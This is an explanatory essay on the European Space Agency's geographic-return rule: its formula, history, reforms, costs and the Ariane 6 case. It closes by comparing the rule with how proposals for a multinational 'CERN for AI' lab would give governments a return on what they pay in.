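# The European Space Agency's geographic-return rule and what it implies for a shared AI lab

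## What ESA's geographic-return rule is and how it works

Governments that fund a shared technology project each want to know how much of the money will come back to companies at home. The European Space Agency (ESA), through which 23 European states run space programmes together, addresses this with its geographic-return rule, or *juste retour* in French. Under the rule, a state's industry should receive a share of ESA's contracts that matches the state's share of the contributions. Roughly 90% of ESA's budget goes to contracts with European space companies, according to Taiatu, Ferrazzani and colleagues in *ESA Law*. In November 2025, ministers meeting in Bremen committed €22.3 billion to the agency, the largest sum in its history (ESA, 2025).

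Every member state must help pay for ESA's mandatory activities, on a scale based on the size of its economy. These activities are mainly the science programme, basic technology research and common infrastructure. ESA says they account for about 20% of member states' contributions. The rest goes to optional programmes, such as rockets, Earth observation and telecommunications, and each state decides which to join and how much to contribute. (The European Union and the weather-satellite organisation Eumetsat also pay ESA to manage projects for them, and separate agreements govern who gets that work.) For example, ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), the final tally from the Bremen meeting, shows that Germany put €158.7 million into a new support scheme for the Ariane 6 rocket and nothing into the matching scheme for the smaller Vega C. An Italian company builds the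 Vega C, and Italy supplied half the money for its scheme.

A shared AI lab would raise the same question about who gets what back. "CERN for AI" is a loose name for proposals to create a publicly backed, multinational AI research lab, after the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The proposals differ on many points, including who should belong, but in all of them governments would pool large sums and then buy from companies based in only some of the contributing countries. People who design such labs look at ESA because it has been doing this for fifty years with a written formula.

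### The return coefficient

ESA keeps score with a number. A state's return coefficient is its percentage share of the contracts that ESA awards among member states, divided by its percentage share of the contributions:

$$\text{return coefficient} = \frac{\text{state's share of the weighted value of contracts among member states}}{\text{state's share of contributions}}$$

The target is 1. The legal text is Annex V of the ESA Convention, the agency's founding treaty. Japan's space agency, JAXA, hosts a full copy on its website as *Annex V*.

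"Weighted" means that how much each euro of a contract counts depends on the technological interest of the work. The Council, in which all the member states sit, sets the weighting factors, and a single large contract can have more than one. The reason is presumably that governments want their firms to learn from the work, so contracts with little technological interest should use up less of a country's entitlement.

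In an invented example, three states, A, B and C, contribute 50%, 30% and 20% of a €1 billion budget, and ESA spends all of it on contracts with their companies. Firms in A win €560 million, firms in B €300 million and firms in C €140 million. If €100 million of A's contracts are for routine work with an assumed weight of 0.5, A's contracts count as €510 million and the total as €950 million.

| State | Pays in | Wins | Coefficient | Weighted value | Coefficient after weighting |
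|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €500m | €560m | 1.12 | €510m | 1.07 |
| B | €300m | €300m | 1.00 | €300m | 1.05 |
| C | €200m | €140m | 0.70 | €140m | 0.74 |

B's coefficient goes up although B has won no new work, because every state's coefficient depends on the total. The weighting also makes C look slightly better off without giving it any work.

The total counts only contracts awarded among member states, and leaves out whatever ESA buys elsewhere or spends on itself. Suppose that €400 million of the same budget went to suppliers outside the three countries, and that firms in A, B and C won €336 million, €180 million and €84 million of the rest. Without weighting, the coefficients would again be 1.12, 1.00 and 0.70, even though C would have paid in €200 million and got only €84 million back. The coefficient measures only how members divide the work that stays among them, so it does not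 show how much of their money is spent elsewhere.

It also follows that the average of the coefficients, weighted by each state's contribution, must be exactly 1 (provided both sets of shares cover the same states), so one state can be above 1 only if another is below it. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* gives the commonly reported figure, a ratio in practice of between 0.9 and 0.95 for all member states over five years. But by the treaty's formula, the states' coefficients cannot all be below 1. The figure may be a minimum that every state reaches, or it may compare contracts directly with payments, which would fit, since about a tenth of the budget never goes to industry.

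ESA computes the coefficient for each programme as well as overall, and it has fixed a minimum return for each category of programme. Under ESA's guidance to bidders, a country's surplus in one programme may not make up for a shortfall in another. Other ESA texts are less strict. *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*, for example, describes a balance that the agency assesses as a whole over set periods, with extra constraints on any programme that might upset it.

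### How ESA enforces the rule

ESA starts enforcing the rule before any company bids. For a contract above a certain value, Annex V requires the Director General to first get the Council's approval for how the agency plans to buy. The invitation to tender may then name the countries whose firms can take part, in which case every company in a consortium must come from one of them. Under the treaty, a firm's own government must agree to any industrial-policy decision that would exclude the firm from a whole field of ESA work.

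Companies then do much of the balancing themselves. The prime contractor, which holds the main contract and hires the subcontractors, has to assemble a team whose national shares of the work match what the participating states have paid into the project. If A, B and C were funding a satellite in the proportions above, a prime contractor from A that could build nearly all of it in its own factories would still have to give about 30% of the work to firms in B and 20% to firms in C.

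This gives a company a reason to appear more local than it is, so ESA audits nationality. Its criteria are where the firm has its registered office, where it makes decisions and does research, and on whose territory the work will happen. The auditors give most weight to where the value is added. They look hardest at subsidiaries and at companies in states whose return is too low, where an office that does little real work would be most useful. When a case remains doubtful, the Council decides. Before the euro, ESA also had a cruder check. It relied largely on the currency of payment to tell where work was being done, and required bidders to quote in the currency of the country actually doing it.

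ESA calculates the coefficients every quarter, cumulatively, and holds a formal review every three years. If a state is below the lower limit at the review, the Director General must propose measures that would correct the imbalance within a year while following the normal contract rules. If the imbalance remains after that year, the treaty calls for a second set of proposals, in which correcting it "takes precedence over the Agency's rules governing the placing of contracts".

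The amount of work this moves depends on the limit. In the unweighted example, with a total of €1 billion, raising C to 0.8 means moving €20 million of contracts to its firms from other countries' firms. Raising C to 0.96, a limit ESA has used, means moving €52 million.

### Origins and the 1997 reform

The idea of geographic return is older than ESA and began as a departure from CERN's contracting rules. In 1962 ten countries signed the convention of the European Space Research Organisation, one of ESA's two predecessors. The first draft followed CERN's convention, under which major contracts went to the lowest bid that met the laboratory's technical and delivery requirements. It did not provide for dividing the work by country. According to ESA's *The ESRO Convention and 'juste retour'* (2014), Austria, which did not become a founding member, suggested that every member should have some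 guaranteed return. Under the signed convention, orders were to be spread among members "as equitably as possible". It was unclear what that meant in practice, and the finance committee argued about it for three years.

The ESA Convention turned the phrase into a formula. It opened for signature on 30 May 1975 and took effect when France ratified it on 30 October 1980, according to ESA's *The European Space Agency as a mechanism and an actor* (2018). Annex V set the lower limit at 0.8 for the first three years and allowed the Council to change it afterwards, but never to below 0.8. Under the convention's article on industrial policy, ESA should also be cost-effective and use free competitive bidding, "except where this should be incompatible with other defined objectives", and equitable participation is one of those objectives.

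By the 1990s the limit had risen to 0.96. The ESA Council's *Resolution on the European Space Agency's industrial policy*, adopted on 4 March 1997, records that Sweden, Switzerland and Finland were all below it at the end of 1996. The Council ordered special measures worth 33 million ECU (the euro's predecessor) to bring Sweden and Switzerland up to the limit. It charged these measures to the states with surpluses above 10 million ECU, in proportion to their surpluses. It also decided to replace the running tally, which went back to 1972, with a new one on 1 January 2000, so that old imbalances would stop determining new contracts.

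The resolution set different future thresholds for different kinds of spending. In mandatory activities, it guaranteed each state a coefficient of at least 0.9 at each review, held every three years, with any shortfall to be made up over the following three years. In optional development programmes, in which ESA builds something large, the winning industrial team had to give each participating state at least 80% of the work that its declared contribution would ideally earn. The state's payment would then be adjusted to match the work, within a range of 80% to 120% of its declared contribution.

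Suppose A, B and C had declared €500 million, €300 million and €200 million, and the best bid gave their firms €540 million, €300 million and €160 million of work. C's portion is exactly 80% of its ideal, so the bid is admissible. A then pays €540 million and C pays €160 million. Leaving weighting aside, every coefficient is now 1, and no contracts have moved. For the smaller preparatory programmes that come before development, the Council went further and told ESA to disregard geographic return when it chose the teams. ESA would restore the balance in the technology work later, by adjusting what each state paid in the next period.

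### Fair return and the European Launcher Challenge

The idea of choosing the team first and settling the balance between countries afterwards had appeared in print by 1997. ESA presented a version of it as new at a conference in Frankfurt in late November 2024, under the name "fair return". (Older ESA pages use that name for *juste retour* itself.) Advanced Television's *ESA introduces Fair Return structure* (2024) reported that under the new scheme the company or consortium that wins a contract chooses how to spend its value, first for launch contracts and later for satellites.

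Accounts differ on what happens after contractors are chosen. De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* describes prime contractors building the best team they can, whatever its nationality, knowing they might have to change subcontractors later. Toni Tolker-Nielsen, then ESA's director of space transportation, described to European Spaceflight a "Fair Contribution" concept in which ESA would align states' contributions with the outcome of the procurement. Changing subcontractors moves work to the countries that provided the money, but may lose some of the efficiency of choosing freely. Aligning contributions keeps the team intact, but requires a government to pay more because its companies did well, and to have the money to do so. Some of the industry officials in de Selding's account doubted that governments would accept what looked to them like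 a de facto subsidy.

After complaints that the rule added cost and delay, member states approved a review group, the "Tiger Team", with members from governments, industry and ESA's executive. It reported to the Council on 16 and 17 December 2024. The group upheld the principle but recommended applying it more simply, with fewer separate lines on which ESA has to balance each country's return and more programmes set up as broad envelopes of money. ESA's Director General, Josef Aschbacher, told reporters afterwards that "there's no question about whether geo-return should or should not be applied", European Spaceflight reported.

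The European Launcher Challenge, an optional programme to help new European companies bring rockets to market, was a test of fair return. Tolker-Nielsen had said in October 2024 that it would have no geographic-return constraints, and in ESA (2025), the speech that opened the Bremen negotiations, Aschbacher promised that industry would develop the launchers "with partners and technologies of their choice". The companies got that freedom, but at the same meeting the governments decided how much each company would receive, and they mostly chose companies from their own countries. According to the subscription tables, France put all of its €179 million into Maia, the rocket of the French company MaiaSpace, and Spain put all of its €169 million into Miura 5, from the Spanish company PLD Space. Germany gave about 98% of its €363 million to two German firms, Rocket Factory Augsburg and Isar Aerospace.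 Norway's allocated money also went to Isar, which launches from a Norwegian spaceport. The UK left €112 million of its €144 million undistributed.

This makes the Launcher Challenge a fairly easy test. Prime contractors could look for suppliers anywhere, but almost no government had to fund another country's prime contractor, which is what sceptics expected governments to resist. National balance now came from the choice of which companies to fund rather than the choice of subcontractors.

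ESA announced the first contracts on 27 August 2026, worth €197.8 million for Isar, €186.9 million for Rocket Factory Augsburg and €158.9 million for PLD Space. Each company's home state supplies most of the money, according to ESA's *First contracts kick off European Launcher Challenge* (2026), which does not break the spending down by the suppliers' countries. A company must reach orbit by the end of 2027 before ESA releases the part meant for operational launches, and must demonstrate any upgrade to its rocket by the end of 2028, according to Parsonson (2026), *ESA Awards €544 Million in European Launcher Challenge Contracts*. MaiaSpace was still waiting for its contract in mid-November. The talks had been complicated because it was the only company to ask for support through launch contracts rather than technical development, according to Parsonson (2026), *ESA Explains Delay in Signing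 MaiaSpace Launcher Challenge Contract*.

Reform of the general rule has moved more slowly. European Spaceflight had expected member states to vote on a revised policy at the Bremen meeting. Ministers approved two resolutions there, which, judging by their titles, concerned Europe's future in space and the funding of mandatory activities. On 9 December 2025, Aschbacher (2025) said in *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* that ESA "will also update its procurement rules and geo-return frameworks". ESA (2026) listed no decision on geographic return among the published outcomes of the Council's meeting of 21 and 22 October 2026. The preparations it described for the next ministerial meeting, in Rome on 15 December, are about space exploration. By October 2026, the only part of the reform that had clearly reached signed contracts was the Launcher Challenge,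 a €902 million programme that made up about 4% of what ministers committed in Bremen.

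## What the rule has gained and cost ESA

The main argument for geographic return is that it brings in money. A minister who wants to put €100 million into a European satellite programme has to win over a finance ministry that could spend the money at home. Under the rule, the minister can promise that most of it will come back as contracts for domestic companies, so governments should pay more into optional programmes than they otherwise would. Small countries should gain too, because their companies can work on and learn from spacecraft that no small country could afford alone. Once a project employs people in ten countries, cancelling it eliminates jobs in all ten, which protects both good and bad projects from a change of government in one country.

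Even critics mostly accept that the rule brings in public money. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, recommended abolishing it in a report on European competitiveness for the EU, as European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy* recounts. Yet he granted that the rule had drawn large national budgets into shared programmes. The European Space Policy Institute, a Vienna think tank that ESA helped to found, replied in ESPI's *The Draghi Report* (2024) that abolition could cost ESA some of its funding. Eurospace, the space industry's trade association, credits the rule in *Towards an evolution of the ESA Geographical Return* with making a European space sector possible, and finds it hard to imagine what could replace the public funding it secures. ESA's own defence is that its members want the rule, which Aschbacher called "absolutely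 important for the Member States", according to European Spaceflight. None of the four estimated how much less governments would pay without it.

### What governments paid for in 2025

The Bremen meeting of November 2025 is the best recent evidence of what governments will pay for, but it is ambiguous. Aschbacher asked for €22.254 billion, and ministers approved €22.070 billion on the day, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *ESA Member States Pledge Record Level of Funding* (2025). The final count of €22.3 billion matched the request, whereas ESA usually gets 90–93% of what it requests. *Europe's Falcon Moment*, a 2026 policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that the total was roughly 30% higher than for the previous three years.

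But the rule was in force in both periods, so it cannot by itself explain the increase. Aschbacher attributed the increase to space's growing importance to daily life, the economy and defence. The UK, Sweden and Romania cut their subscriptions under the same rule while the other countries raised theirs.

ESA's detailed subscription tables fit the political argument somewhat better. Spain alone funded a €325 million part of European Resilience from Space, a new Earth-observation programme. The rule therefore entitles Spanish companies to practically all the work on that part, and the Spanish government also gets ESA's technical management. Poland was the largest contributor to another part of the programme, with €55 million against Germany's €15 million. Governments offered €167 million for that part, though ESA had asked for only €100 million. By contrast, the much larger exploration programme,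 which covers the Moon, Mars and low Earth orbit, fell €797 million short of its €3.77 billion target. Governments may simply care more about border surveillance than about exploring Mars, but the figures show that states will give ESA large sums for projects in which they can expect a large share of the work.

### What the national evaluations measure

Two governments have commissioned or carried out evaluations of what ESA membership brings them. *Evaluating the benefits of the UK's investments in the European Space Agency* (Bryan, Coringrato and colleagues, 2025), produced for the UK Space Agency by a team from RAND Europe and the research company Ipsos, estimated that every £1 of public investment in ESA programmes yields £7.49 of direct benefit to the British economy. The team studied how ESA contracts affected companies' turnover, employment, productivity and research spending. Its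 methods include difference-in-differences, which compares how companies change after winning contracts with how other companies change over the same period. This is better than asking winners whether they benefited, although companies that win contracts may have been about to grow faster anyway.

The UK also achieved near parity in its return, partly because its space agency had worked to raise the figure. Bryan and colleagues found that the UK does well at securing leadership of high-profile missions, but has few prime contractors, which limits how much it can benefit from these opportunities. It also has limited capacity to build, test and integrate a whole mission. Membership of ESA since 1975 has not given the UK an industry that can do every stage of the work.

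Canada, which takes part in ESA under a cooperation agreement, evaluated its participation with a simpler design. The Canadian Space Agency's *Evaluation of the European Space Agency Contribution Program* draws on documents, financial data, 43 interviews and five case studies. In the first four years of the period it covers, Canadian organisations signed 125 ESA contracts worth about €59 million, an average of less than €500,000 each. The recipients included 44 companies and 13 universities. Canada's return coefficient has historically been close to 1.00, but the coefficient leaves out overhead. The evaluators could not determine how much of Canada's money went to ESA's overhead, though rough estimates suggested that it might be a significant amount.

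The Canadian case also complicates the claim that a good return raises contributions. Canada's investment stayed roughly flat for twenty years despite the favourable coefficient, while space missions became much more expensive. At Bremen, however, Canada put €91.5 million into one Earth-observation programme and €75 million into exploration, which looks like a sharp increase. A good return may remove a reason for a government not to fund ESA, but the government still needs some other reason to contribute.

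Both evaluations measure the value of membership, not the effect of the rule. Measuring the rule's effect would require comparing the UK in ESA today with the UK in an ESA that awarded contracts purely on merit. A British company that would have won its contract anyway contributes to the £7.49 with or without the rule. National evaluations also count only one side of a transfer. If the rule moves a €10 million contract from a German firm to a British one, the British evaluation includes the benefits but omits Germany's loss and any extra ESA paid for the work.

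### Where the extra cost comes from

A prime contractor usually keeps suppliers' prices down by threatening to go elsewhere, and the rule weakens that threat. Suppose a rocket needs a part that a firm in country B offers for €10 million and a firm in country C offers for €13 million. If the prime contractor still owes C some work, and no other company in C could usefully contribute, the contractor will have to take the more expensive offer. The firm in C may then realise that it can ask for €15 million. The higher price would even raise C's return coefficient, since the formula counts what ESA pays regardless of whether the price was good.

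Draghi also pointed out that prime contractors cannot easily replace a supplier that performs badly. ESPI defended the rule but agreed that this affects schedules and costs, and that ESA should give companies more freedom to choose suppliers. ESA has responded with its fair-return reform, under which contractors choose their teams first.

Draghi also objected that the rule duplicates capacity in markets too small to support it. The Belfer Center likewise blames it for spreading scarce engineers across redundant national programmes. This duplication can coexist with captive suppliers, because even if three European companies make similar equipment, the prime contractor may realistically be able to use only the one whose country is still short of work. Europe then pays to maintain three production lines but gets little competition. ESPI argues that the wider supplier base makes Europe more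 resilient and encourages competition within it. That argument is more convincing when a project can switch suppliers after a failure.

Dividing the work also creates interfaces. When two companies make what one could have made, somebody has to specify how the pieces fit together, write an extra contract and test the combination. If the combination fails, each company can blame the other. Eurospace considers this fragmentation an inevitable result of the rule. It names the fragmentation and the large control mechanism that ESA needs as the rule's first real limitation, but still wants ESA to keep the rule, with leaner procurement.

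But some of the fragmentation in European space has causes other than the geographic-return rule. The Belfer Center's main example of waste is countries buying their own satellite constellations, each with its own interfaces and encryption. ESA exists to prevent such separate buying. *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes fragmentation among institutions and sources of finance as well as companies. If abolishing the rule led governments to spend more at home, it could reduce fragmentation inside ESA's programmes but increase it elsewhere.

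The rule also slows procurement and takes staff to run. ESA places about 1,600 contracts a year, according to Advanced Television, and each affects the national balance. In some programmes, a Canadian company may need a letter of support from its own space agency before it can bid or join a team. Canada has about 30 delegates on ESA's boards and committees, though Canada's internal costs for taking part are only 1–2% of what it invests.

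ESA does not seem to publish the cost of monitoring national returns, but France's public audit court, the Cour des comptes, has calculated what ESA charges for management as a whole. Its report *Transport spatial* (2014) found that ESA kept €441 million of the €7.19 billion that states paid into its space-transport programmes from 2003 to 2012, or 6.1%. For new rockets alone, it kept 13.5%. The charges jumped in 2010, when ESA changed its cost accounting, so the figures for the years before that may be too low. This money covers all of ESA's work in running a programme, including its engineers' technical supervision. Monitoring returns can account for only part of it, so it is probably a modest expense for ESA. If the rule has larger costs, they come from higher prices and delays in the industrial work.

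Finally, the rule may protect established companies. A firm that already supplies most of its country's return is hard to replace, because its government would have to find another domestic company to do the work. The Belfer Center argues that ESA's procurement strongly favours incumbents by design, but it is criticising both geographic return and cost-plus contracts, under which the customer covers a company's costs and adds a fee. Cost-plus contracts give companies little reason to economise, and they would favour established firms even if ESA ignored nationality. ESA has begun to pay some newer companies for reaching milestones, through the Boost! scheme and the later Launcher Challenge. The Belfer Center considers both a useful start but wants them to be about ten times larger.

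### The case of Ariane 6

Critics of the rule most often cite the example of Ariane 6, Europe's heavy-lift rocket. ESA's members decided to develop it in 2014, in response to American competition. It first flew in July 2024, and its first commercial mission followed in March 2025, five years behind schedule by the Belfer Center's count.

The most specific evidence against the rule comes from Philippe Baptiste, then head of the French space agency, CNES. He said the rule left ArianeGroup, the prime contractor for Ariane 6, with "no room to maneuver" over suppliers and prices, as reported in European Spaceflight's *CNES Boss on Damage Control for ArianeGroup on Ariane 6 Failures*. He also said a large subcontractor in a neighbouring country was demanding price increases of nearly 60% while that country's space agency complained about the programme's cost. This is an example of the captive-supplier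 problem. If the subcontractor's work made up a tenth of the rocket's cost, meeting the demand in full would have added 6% to the total.

Baptiste was not neutral. France is the leading state in Ariane, ArianeGroup has its headquarters there, and the headline suggests he was defending the company against criticism of its performance. He also described a demand, not the price ArianeGroup eventually paid. Still, his account is specific, and it matches what one would expect from a supplier that knows it is hard to replace.

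Much of the delay had other causes. IEDOM, a French central-banking institution for the overseas departments, attributed an 18-month delay to the pandemic and technical difficulties. The return rule may have made some of the technical difficulties worse by splitting responsibility among companies, but nobody seems to have shown this for a particular fault. According to de Selding's *ESA estimates Ariane 6 cost overrun, Covid and non-Covid*, ESA audited the overrun to separate problems related to Covid from those for which the contractors were responsible. ESA would presumably have attributed any extra cost that arose from how 13 countries had divided the work to the contractors.

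The gap in European launches is also separate from the cost of Ariane 6. The Space Review lists the rocket's delays as only one cause. Europe had also retired Ariane 5, lost access to Russia's Soyuz rocket after the invasion of Ukraine, and grounded the smaller Vega C after a failure in late 2022. As a result, successful European launches fell from 15 in 2021 to three in 2023, according to the Belfer Center. Geographic return might explain some of the Ariane 6 delay, but it did not cause the loss of Soyuz.

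Price is the more lasting problem. Ariane 6 has no reusable first stage, while SpaceX lands and reuses the first stage of its Falcon 9. Draghi blamed Europe's failure to respond on the combination of complex decision-making, geographic return and the lack of a preference for European rockets. The Cour des comptes' *Rapport public annuel 2019* predicted, five years before Ariane 6 first flew, that the rocket would be only a temporary answer to American competition. A rule that gives many countries a stake in existing production lines may well discourage a radical redesign. But SpaceX also had large fixed-price contracts from NASA and a much larger government launch market, advantages that Europe would have lacked under any procurement rule.

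In January 2013 France's audit court suggested that the government study whether France could manage the development of new rockets outside ESA. The prime minister acknowledged that this might have practical advantages, but rejected it as a step backwards for Europe in space. This response suggests that the shared programme has considerable political value.

### EU programmes without the rule

Galileo, the EU's satellite-navigation system, follows EU procurement rules, which call for open competition and set no national quotas, even though ESA manages much of the work. The Belfer Center rates Galileo as more accurate than GPS for civilian users. This shows that European countries can build a demanding space system together without promising each of them a share of the contracts, though it does not show that competition lowered Galileo's cost.

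The EU's newer project IRIS², a planned constellation of secure communications satellites, makes EU procurement look less attractive. According to ESPI, only one consortium was left to bid and governments put direct political pressure on the process, resulting in significant delay and a higher price for taxpayers. Removing a formal quota evidently does not stop governments from pursuing national interests. They may just do so less visibly, and a small country without a large aerospace company has less to bargain with.

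The EU can also do without the rule more easily because of how it raises money. Galileo's funding comes from the EU's common seven-year budget, so no country can refuse to pay for it because its firms lost a contract. ESA's optional programmes, by contrast, depend on each government choosing to join. But Copernicus, the EU's Earth-observation programme, relies partly on the kind of voluntary funding that geographic return is meant to encourage. ESA's members have subscribed €3.1 billion (in 2019 prices) to the 2020–2028 phase of the Copernicus satellites, with Germany, France and Italy supplying nearly three-quarters.

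There appears to be no good estimate of how much the rule reduces ESA's efficiency, but the data for one might exist. According to ESPI's figures, ESA managed €2.03 billion of EU money and €4.58 billion of national contributions in 2022, so it was buying spacecraft under two sets of rules. A researcher could compare prices and delays for similar equipment under each. The comparison would be difficult because the EU tends to buy operational systems, while ESA's own programmes develop new ones, which go wrong more often under any rules.

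Without such an estimate, one can at least work out how large the inefficiency would have to be to outweigh the extra money. Let $B$ be ESA's budget with the rule, $s$ the fraction of it that governments would withhold if the rule disappeared, and $c$ the fraction by which the rule raises the cost of the work. With the rule, the budget buys work that would otherwise have cost $B/(1+c)$. Without it, ESA could buy $B(1-s)$. It therefore gets more done with the rule as long as

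$$c < \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

If, without the rule, governments would withhold 20% of the €22.3 billion they committed in Bremen, the rule would be worth keeping unless it raised costs by more than 25%. If they would withhold only 5%, the limit would be just over 5%, and a few suppliers like the one Baptiste described could raise costs by more than that.

This calculation is from ESA's point of view, and a European taxpayer might see it differently. Governments that paid less to ESA would probably spend some of the difference on national programmes, so European space would not lose all the money. The value of that spending would depend on whether the programmes worked together, and the Belfer Center's examples of incompatible national constellations suggest they might not. The brief proposes a European space research agency that would ignore national quotas, but concedes that smaller countries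 might, with some justification, see this as a transfer of money to the space industries of Toulouse and Munich. To keep their support, it suggests giving them a say in where offices and test facilities go.

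## What proposals for a shared AI lab say about national returns

A state that pays into ESA gets contracts for its companies. Proposals for a shared AI lab offer governments a wider range of returns: work for a national AI company, shares in the lab, a data centre, access to the models, or researchers who come home with more expertise. Of the proposals discussed here, only the EuroAI memorandum adopts ESA's geographic-return rule. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) and *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) both cite ESA as an example of good governance and separately warn that governments will favour their own industries, but neither takes a position on geographic return.

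### Contracts in proportion to payments

The EuroAI memorandum proposes a €58 billion AI body modelled on ESA and on EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing programme. It adopts ESA's return coefficient and sets it at 0.90 over rolling five-year periods. The memorandum is an online post with little standing, but it shows what copying the rule would involve.

If the coefficient works as it does at ESA, 0.90 has to be a minimum, since the states' average must be 1. If a country supplied 10% of the money, or €5.8 billion, the rule would guarantee its firms 9% of the contracts the lab awards among members. If the lab spent everything on such contracts, the country's firms could receive €580 million less than the country paid in before anyone had to correct the balance.

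If every country had the same minimum, the rule would fix in advance where 90% of the contract money goes, leaving 10% open to competition. A country that contributed 20% of the funding could win at most 28% of the contract money, its guaranteed 18% plus all of the open 10%. A 90% minimum is about as strict as ESA's 1997 guarantee for mandatory activities, and stricter than the 80% ESA then required in optional development programmes.

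The rolling period makes the rule more lenient. Suppose a country that pays 10% wins 5%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13% of the contracts in five successive years, with the same total spending each year. Its average is 9%, so its coefficient is exactly 0.90. If it wins only 6% in the sixth year, the coefficient still rises to 0.92, because the worse first year drops out of the calculation. ESA's old running tally never dropped earlier years. A five-year window would let a lab put a large data centre in one country and compensate other countries later, but a country that did badly early on might lose its claim to compensation.

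### Work for each country's AI company

Tan and colleagues want middle powers such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain to set up a joint "Public AI Company" that would build and sell frontier models. To prevent political capture, they want "no permanent national quotas for contributions". They probably mean that no country should have a fixed share of the work, because they use "national contributions" elsewhere for the aircraft parts that each Airbus country builds, and the sentence follows a warning about governments supporting national companies. "Contributions" could instead mean money.

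Yet their design gives every country some work. Each government would name at least one "national entity" that is already good at some part of building AI, either a private company such as France's Mistral or a public lab such as Spain's national supercomputing centre. The joint company would pool computing power, coordinate pre-training (the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) and sell a single product. The national entities would adapt the models to local languages and run them in local data centres.

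Tan and colleagues compare the division of work among national labs to Airbus, in which France specialised in avionics and final assembly, Germany in fuselages, Britain in wings and Spain in tail sections. They also compare some of the national entities to flag-carrying airlines, because each entity would own and operate its own version of the models. A paying state would therefore get a job for its lab and a national AI service, but the proposal includes no formula for the size of either.

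Unlike under a quota, the jobs could move between countries. Tan and colleagues want to start with four labs rather than twenty and let members specialise in what they prove good at. If one country's lab tests models for the company and a lab elsewhere becomes better at it, the work could move there. The first country would then have only its local service, while still paying for pre-training done by foreigners. Some governments might accept that, but others would demand a guarantee like ESA's. The proposal has no agreed way to settle that dispute beyond choosing partners carefully and keeping the company focused on its product.

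Tan and colleagues credit transparent governance at CERN and ESA with keeping governments politically and financially committed. For ESA, this explanation omits the contracts for domestic companies that also attract governments. A lab that copied ESA's transparency without promising such contracts might not get the same commitment. Tan and colleagues also list Galileo, whose procurement has no national quotas, among the projects that suffered from disagreements between member states.

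### Shares in the lab

Owning shares in the lab would give states a return without restricting whom the lab buys from. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, suggests a shareholder system that would favour smaller countries while still encouraging larger ones to invest more. The lab would earn money by licensing its models and applications or charging for online access to them. It could spend the revenue on more research or use it to reduce what taxpayers pay.

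Juijn and colleagues don't specify how the shares would work, and their two aims conflict. Suppose states A, B and C again supply 50%, 30% and 20% of the money. If the lab makes a profit of €1 billion, splits a tenth of it equally and divides the rest in proportion to payments, A receives €483 million, B €303 million and C €213 million. C gets slightly more than 20% of the profit, and A gets slightly less than half. A larger equal portion would help C more, but A would get less for each extra euro it put in.

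Profit also conflicts with openness. Under CFG's more detailed blueprint, which Petropoulos and colleagues wrote the following year, governments could expect a dividend mainly if the lab's models turned out to be too dangerous to share. The lab would start by giving its models away. If they became too dangerous for that, it would license them to vetted companies in exchange for funding. It would run the models itself and sell the service only if they became more dangerous still. Those sales might bring in more than the lab's research costs and leave a surplus for member countries. The legal form that Petropoulos and colleagues prefer, an EU "joint undertaking", allows profits to go to members if the governing board agrees.

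*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) relies much more heavily on ownership. It describes a lab that would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, paid for mostly by the treasuries of a coalition that might start with the EU, Canada and Australia. Under what Leicht calls an "Airbus model of strategic ownership", the states would take the early risk and own the lab, and could sell some of their shares if it succeeded. They could not withdraw their stake early, so a government that left would directly lose the money it had put in, whereas a government that pulls out of ESA puts jobs at risk.

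Tan and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson from Airbus to Leicht. They would keep the national labs and give each a role, while Leicht would spend about $25 billion to buy roughly half of the coalition's existing AI sector. Leicht's project would then absorb the teams with little regard for how their companies had organised them, since those companies have not reached the frontier. A country whose best AI company was absorbed would get shares in return and might keep some of the staff. Leicht doesn't expect governments to do any of this, and offers the plan partly to show sceptics and enthusiasts what a serious attempt would cost.

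A finance ministry may well prefer contracts to shares. A firm that builds a satellite part for ESA gets paid even if the launch fails, whereas shares in an AI lab pay nothing unless the lab makes money or somebody wants to buy them. Shares are also a poor political substitute for contracts, because voters in a factory town are unlikely to reward a minister for a stake in a lab abroad. The great advantage of shares is that every member gains if the lab buys the best equipment at the lowest price. Under geographic return, a member can gain from an expensive contract that goes to one of its own firms.

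In 2025 the research organisation Forethought proposed Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Intelsat began in 1964, under American leadership, as a jointly owned network of communications satellites. Its founding agreement required it to buy the best equipment at the best price, and to spread contracts in proportion to members' shares only when bids were comparable. This weak form of geographic return adds little to costs, but it doesn't help a country whose companies never make comparable bids.

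### Sites, research money and votes

Governments may also want some of the lab on their own territory. Juijn and colleagues argue that a lab spread across all its members would fail, because AI chips have to exchange data at high speed during large training runs, and top researchers are so scarce that the lab should gather them in one place. They propose a single hub for researchers and between one and five campuses for computing. With 27 EU countries as potential members, most would host nothing. Juijn and colleagues say these members could still use the lab's research, data and models remotely, and would take part in the benefit-sharing scheme.

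Petropoulos and colleagues soften this by splitting the research in two. Sensitive work, and projects that need a permanent team, would mostly happen in-house. The rest would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence research agency, in which programme directors pay universities and companies elsewhere to work on a problem. Petropoulos and colleagues point out that this second track would let more countries benefit from the lab's funding without compromising on the best central location. This track is the closest their blueprint comes to the purpose of geographic return, but no country would be guaranteed a set amount, and programme directors would be free to choose their partners.

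They also suggest that countries hosting the main hub or a computing hub could contribute more, for example by paying for the infrastructure themselves. This resembles the "fair contribution" idea at ESA, under which a state's payment depends on the work it receives. Such an arrangement may be easier for a data centre, because a government knows whether it will be the host before construction starts and doesn't have to wait for the result of a competition.

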